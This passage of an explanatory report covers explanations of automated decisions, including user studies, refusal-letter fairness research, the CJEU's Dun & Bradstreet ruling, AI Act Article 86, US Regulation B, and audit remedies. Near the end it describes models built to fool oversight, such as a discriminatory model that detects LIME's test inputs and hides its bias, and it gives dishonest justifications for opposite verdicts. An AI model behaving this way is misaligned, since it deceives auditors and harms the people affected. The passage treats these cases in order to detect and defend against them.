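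The two accounts overlap, because an ideal reasoner would see the way through the maze at once, while real people need the drawing. They differ over the AI's probabilities, which don't let people check an answer but do show how unsure the AI is, which people may not already know. In the shape puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several answers, and people who saw them caught the most errors. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and the probabilities didn't help overall. These results fit Guo and colleagues' account well, though the groups had only 20 people each.

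The written explanations fit Fok and Weld's account less well. They may have helped with LSAT questions because a reader can check the argument against the text, but Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' logical reasoning task as not allowing checking. A student could in principle check an explanation of a shape puzzle against the grid, yet these explanations helped little. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes effort, in which case the explanations didn't make checking much easier.

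The clinicians with the biased models are harder to explain on either account. The highlighting of bone density gave them new information about the model and a quick way to see that something was wrong, but they still followed the model. Perhaps they didn't look closely, or didn't understand what the highlighting meant. So people may still need training, or a prompt to stop and think, before an explanation that contains the right warning changes their decisions.

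The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats an explanation's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility. It includes a study of how people use evidence and explanations to check an AI's verdict on a factual claim. Fok and Weld's account implies that the evidence should matter more, because a reader can compare a source with the claim herself, but to rely on a paragraph about the source she must trust the AI's explanation as well as its verdict. Guo and colleagues' account implies that a paragraph could still help a reader who has the source but doesn't see how it bears on the claim. The thesis also develops explanations of why a fact-checking system is uncertain, which could help people decide what to check.

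### Feeling fairly treated

A lender may want to give reasons even if they don't improve anyone's decisions, because applicants like to have them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three invented refusals: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student who applied for a master's degree. Some people read letters that an official had signed, and others read letters that said the decision was fully automated. They rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. Compared with letters that gave no reason, the ratings rose by:

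| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| "The applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this application failed | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated the officials' decisions as fairer than the automated ones, but giving individual reasons narrowed the gap from more than half a point to about 0.2 points. It made no significant difference overall whether the letter said why the application had failed or what would have changed the outcome.

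Public bodies have good reason to care about this, since people are more likely to accept decisions and obey the law when they think the procedure is fair. But even the phrase about applicable regulations raised the ratings, though it gave people no help in judging the decision. Henning and Langenbach also did not test whether people could tell a correct refusal from a mistaken one. To find out, researchers would have to show people both kinds and see whether they rated them differently.

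Individual reasons may deserve some of their higher ratings. The mother reads that the three daycare centres she chose are full, so she can ask them whether that is true or apply elsewhere. But until she asks, the letter would seem just as fair even if one of them had a place.

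## What must the person affected be told, and can they check it?

People rate a loan refusal as fairer when the lender's letter gives a reason, whether or not the reason is true. So it matters what the law requires the letter to say, and whether the applicant or anyone else can check it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It argued that it could withhold the rest as a trade secret.

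The statement that two factors had equal weight is a poor explanation, even when it is true. The invented lender divides both income and debt by five, so they have equal weight, but an applicant who knew only this couldn't work out why the lender had refused her.

CK also had reason to doubt what she had received, because her score showed a very good credit standing while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the facts the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each fact, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

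The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The judges reasoned that people can't properly exercise their right to contest such decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

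The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that blamed missed payments when its system took no account of them would break the law, even if its letter sounded sensible. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, quotes a passage in which the judges apply this requirement to CK's case. The company had to explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling, meaning the profiling that lost her the contract.

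The company couldn't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The invented lender's one-line sum would probably pass. A lender that uses a neural network has to find a simpler explanation. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate, for example, to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual.

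The law firm Stibbe, in a commentary on the judgment, thinks a national court could accept this alone for credit scoring. That would be a low standard. According to the press release, people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. An applicant who is told "With debts of 5,000 you would have got the loan" doesn't learn that the lender also looked at her income and time in the job. The lender also chose which of several true counterfactuals to send her.

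A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores, must show them to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. CK may therefore never see everything she would need to check the company's account, but the authority or court can see it.

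The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer really weighs the file herself and treats the score as one consideration among several, the right probably doesn't apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

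In some of these cases, the EU's AI Act gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer, which is the organisation using the AI system. *Article 86*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output.

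The limits are considerable:

- The system must be one of the high-risk kinds listed in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Other European or national law can make exceptions.
- The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation, Article 86 doesn't.

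According to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Someone whose bank blocks her account because a program suspects fraud would have to rely on other rules to get an explanation.

The wording is also loose. A lender could tell the applicant that a computer score informed the loan officer's decision and that the main elements were her income, debts and employment. This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but she still wouldn't know how the system produced her score.

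Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear that people can use the right yet. That date is the Act's general starting date, and the Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it for Article 86. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council adopted an amendment that moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and doesn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged.

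A lender could still argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. She could add that they justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and that a lender can explain a refusal without either. Her reading seems slightly better, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

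The Act's rule on existing systems may matter more in practice. If a high-risk system is already in use when the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could therefore claim that it never owes anyone an explanation under Article 86.

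### What American lenders must disclose

American credit law has required reasons for much longer. The invented lender's answers illustrated two ideas, a good track record and an account of the particular decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, uses both, but for different purposes.

A scoring system's track record helps determine whether it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound." To meet this definition, a lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and build it to assess creditworthiness for legitimate business purposes. The lender must also develop and validate the system using accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The definition matters mainly because a lender whose system qualifies may use age to predict repayment, provided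 that it doesn't count an age of 62 or more against anyone. A lender without a qualifying system may consider age only to assess another relevant fact, such as how soon an applicant will retire and have less income.

A lender that meets this standard must still tell a refused applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. So two of the invented lender's four possible answers, "The system is rarely wrong" and "The rule gives you 4, and we require 6," would be unlawful as its only reasons.

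Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must also be factors the system actually scored. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. It must disclose a factor even if the connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to her, as in the commentary's example of the age of her car. A lender that took points off for a low phone battery would have to tell her so if it was a principal reason, but wouldn't have to explain how battery level relates to repaying loans.

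The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares her with people who only just passed. The average applicant here is the one from the Shapley example, and the figures for people who only just passed are invented:

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
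|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant's points | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Average for all applicants | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| **Her shortfall** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average for those who just passed | 6 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Her shortfall** | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first method gives her income and her short time in the job as the principal reasons. The second gives her debt as the main reason and doesn't include her income. Both letters would be lawful and would accurately reflect the score. The second would probably be more useful to her, because she only needs a passing score to get a loan, not the score of an average applicant.

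### Do these laws require a justification?

Tajouri and colleagues argue that European law requires explanations but hardly any justifications. They find no explicit requirement to justify decisions in the GDPR. The AI Act refers to accountability, which in legal theory often involves showing that a decision meets accepted standards, but it doesn't use the word "justification" or frame any duty as a duty to justify. Neither law defines "explanation". Tajouri and colleagues see this as a gap, or at least an ambiguity, in how automated decisions are supposed to become legitimate.

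The American commentary supports, even more clearly than the European texts do, the argument that the law requires an explanation but not a justification. A lender must disclose the age of a car as a reason for its decision, but needn't show why the car's age matters.

BEUC instead sees the right to an explanation as a way to find out whether a decision was justified. On its reading of Article 86, a good explanation should help people discover that a lender used biased data, never properly validated its system or had no effective human oversight. They could then complain to the authorities, or sue under consumer or discrimination law. The CJEU's judgment gives this view some support. The court ties the explanation to the right to contest the decision, and describes the wider right of access as a way for people to check that a company has processed their data lawfully.

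Both sides seem partly right. A right to contest a refusal would be nearly worthless if the lender could answer every objection by repeating its explanation. But the GDPR doesn't set out what the lender has to prove when an applicant objects. It gives the applicant a human reviewer and a chance to put her case. In practice, the lender must explain the refusal first, and has to defend its criteria only if she finds something wrong and pursues it.

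Discrimination law sometimes requires lenders to justify their rules. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender whose neutral-looking rule shuts out far more people of one race may have to show that the rule meets a legitimate business need and that no less harmful rule would meet it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed removing disparate impact from it. Lenders would still have to state their reasons, but American applicants would lose one of the few ways to make a lender justify its rules.

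### A good reason for either decision

Under all these duties, the lender writes its own explanation. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested how far a dishonest organisation could exploit this. They used records of 6,172 people from the Florida data that Angelino and colleagues used for their rule lists. They set aside 1,235 as test cases and treated the other 4,937 as public records that anyone could use to check a stated reason.

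A usable reason could mention at most two facts about a defendant, drawn from the current charge and earlier offences, and never age, sex or race. People in the public records who shared those facts had to have reoffended at a statistically significantly higher or lower rate than everyone else in the records.

This leaves room to justify opposite ratings of the same defendant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 45 percent of people in the records reoffended, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 46 percent. Of 200 people with no earlier convictions, 60 (30 percent) reoffended, with an interval of about 24 to 37 percent. Of 300 people facing a certain charge, 165 (55 percent) did, with an interval of about 49 to 61 percent. Neither group's interval overlaps the overall one, so both differences count as significant. Now take a defendant who has no earlier convictions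 and faces that charge. The court's system can call him low-risk and cite his clean record, or call him high-risk and cite the charge, and whichever reason it gives, he can look it up and find that it is true.

Zhou and Joachims searched every combination of facts for such reasons. In 846 of the 1,235 test cases, or 68 percent, they found at least one reason for each possible verdict, so the organisation could defend whatever it decided. They then tested four systems: the real COMPAS predictions, a system that sorted people by race, a perfect one that knew who would reoffend, and one that decided at random. They found a usable reason for 91 percent of the real predictions, 88 percent of the race-based system's decisions, and 83 percent of the random system's.

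They attribute this to the multiple comparisons problem. Anyone who runs enough tests will find some significant differences by luck, and the defendant doesn't know how many tests the organisation ran. Stricter statistics would not remove the whole difficulty, because the reference class problem would remain. Everybody belongs to many groups whose reoffending rates really do differ, and a dishonest organisation can pick whichever group suits it.

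These reasons are justifications, not explanations, so they would not satisfy the CJEU. But the person who receives one can't tell it from an explanation. The study was a simulation, and Zhou and Joachims didn't ask whether real defendants would accept such reasons. They assumed that people would be satisfied with a reason that was simple, relevant and true to the records.

Researchers have also produced explanations that misrepresent the system they are supposed to describe. Zhou and Joachims cite work in which an unfair model was given a rule list that looked fair and still appeared faithful to the model. Many different rule lists can imitate the same model about equally well, so a dishonest organisation can search for one that leaves out race. In other work, researchers built a racist model for which LIME listed harmless factors as the reasons for its decisions. Many of the altered files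 that LIME tests on a model don't look like any real person's, so a model can detect them, apply a harmless rule to them, and keep discriminating against real applicants.

### Comparing many decisions

A dishonest reason is harder to keep up when people can compare their letters. Zhou and Joachims had the organisation pick one reason for each test case, choosing reasons that conflicted as little as possible with its other decisions. They then looked at everyone to whom a given reason would apply and measured what share of them had received the same verdict. They also let the auditors try reasons of their own, which could mention race. With up to three facts in each reason, the average shares were:

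| System | Organisation's reasons | Auditors' reasons, race allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Real COMPAS predictions | 67% | 69% |
| Sorts people by race | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect predictions | 67% | 68% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |

The first column is almost no help in spotting dishonest reasons. About a third of the people who fitted a reason had received the opposite verdict, both under the real predictions and under the perfect system. A simple reason often fits people whom a system treats differently on other grounds. Zhou and Joachims found no natural cut-off between dishonest reasons and merely simple ones.

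The second column is much more informative. Allowing race raised the figure by 31 points for the racist system and by no more than 2 for the others. Zhou and Joachims are cautious about this increase, partly because the auditors' reasons were also more often unique to a single case, and any reason looks more consistent if it applies to fewer people. They still call the increase the clearest sign of a malicious system in their experiments. But they made the racist system as crude as possible, and one that gave race a small weight would show a much smaller increase.

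The auditors needed only the files and the verdicts to do this, not the organisation's reasons. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outside audits may protect people better than a right to an explanation does, at least against discrimination.

### Three ways to catch a false reason

Suppose the invented lender replaces its sum with a network that refuses everyone from one district. The lender knows this would look bad, so it gives debt as the reason wherever it can. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 live in the district, and 300 of those have debts over 12,000. Of the 600 who live elsewhere, 100 do. The refused applicant lives in the district and owes 15,000, and her letter gives "debts over 12,000" as the reason. Her bank statement confirms her debt. If she looks up the statistics, she may well find that people with such debts default more often. She can't check anything else on her own.

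One remedy is to treat the stated reason as a prediction about other cases. Of the 400 applicants with debts over 12,000, the lender refused 300. If its letter had said that it refuses everyone with such debts, the 100 approvals would prove the letter false. But if the letter gave debt only as one "principal reason", as a letter under Regulation B can, the approvals don't prove it false, because an honest lender might have approved those applicants for their high incomes. This remedy works only if lenders have to state their reasons precisely enough for other cases to prove them false. They should also have to state them before they see those cases, so that they can't choose reasons to fit.

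A lender might respond by making its later decisions match the reasons in its letters, which would be a good result. But a reason can predict decisions well without being their cause. If every applicant in the district had debts over 12,000 and nobody else did, "debts over 12,000" would fit every decision even if the lender had actually decided by district.

Auditors who compare rival reasons across all the files would do better. Debt fits 75 percent of the cases it covers, while living in the district fits all 400. But they would have to think of checking the district, and they couldn't separate it from debt in the example where the two always go together. They would also need sensitive data to look for discrimination by ethnicity. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows more of the organisations that build or use AI systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, exceptionally and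 where strictly necessary. It doesn't give this permission to outside auditors.

The third remedy, independent access to the system, would settle the applicant's case quickly. An inspector changes the debts in her file to 5,000 and runs the network again, and it still refuses her. When the inspector restores her debts and changes only her address, it approves her. This test works even if debt and district always go together among real applicants, because the inspector can change one without the other.

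The lender could show the inspector a different network from the one it uses, or one that recognises tests, like the model that fooled LIME. The inspector should first rerun a few hundred old applications to check that the network reproduces the recorded decisions. The altered files should also be realistic, for instance with an address and debts taken from real applicants. Someone must also have the power to demand access. Under the CJEU's ruling, a data protection authority or court can see information that a company claims is secret. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authorities, and can ask for a test of the system if the documents aren't enough.

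These bodies can't inspect every refusal, so somebody has to choose which to check. BEUC recommends that people first ask for an explanation, then complain if it reveals or suggests a breach. That works when an honest lender has a faulty system. But a successful false explanation doesn't suggest a breach, and in Zhou and Joachims's simulation the racist system could have given nearly nine in ten people a reason that checked out. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company had sent her a very good score for an application that failed. To catch a more careful company, an authority would have to rerun a random sample of refusals, including ones nobody has complained about.
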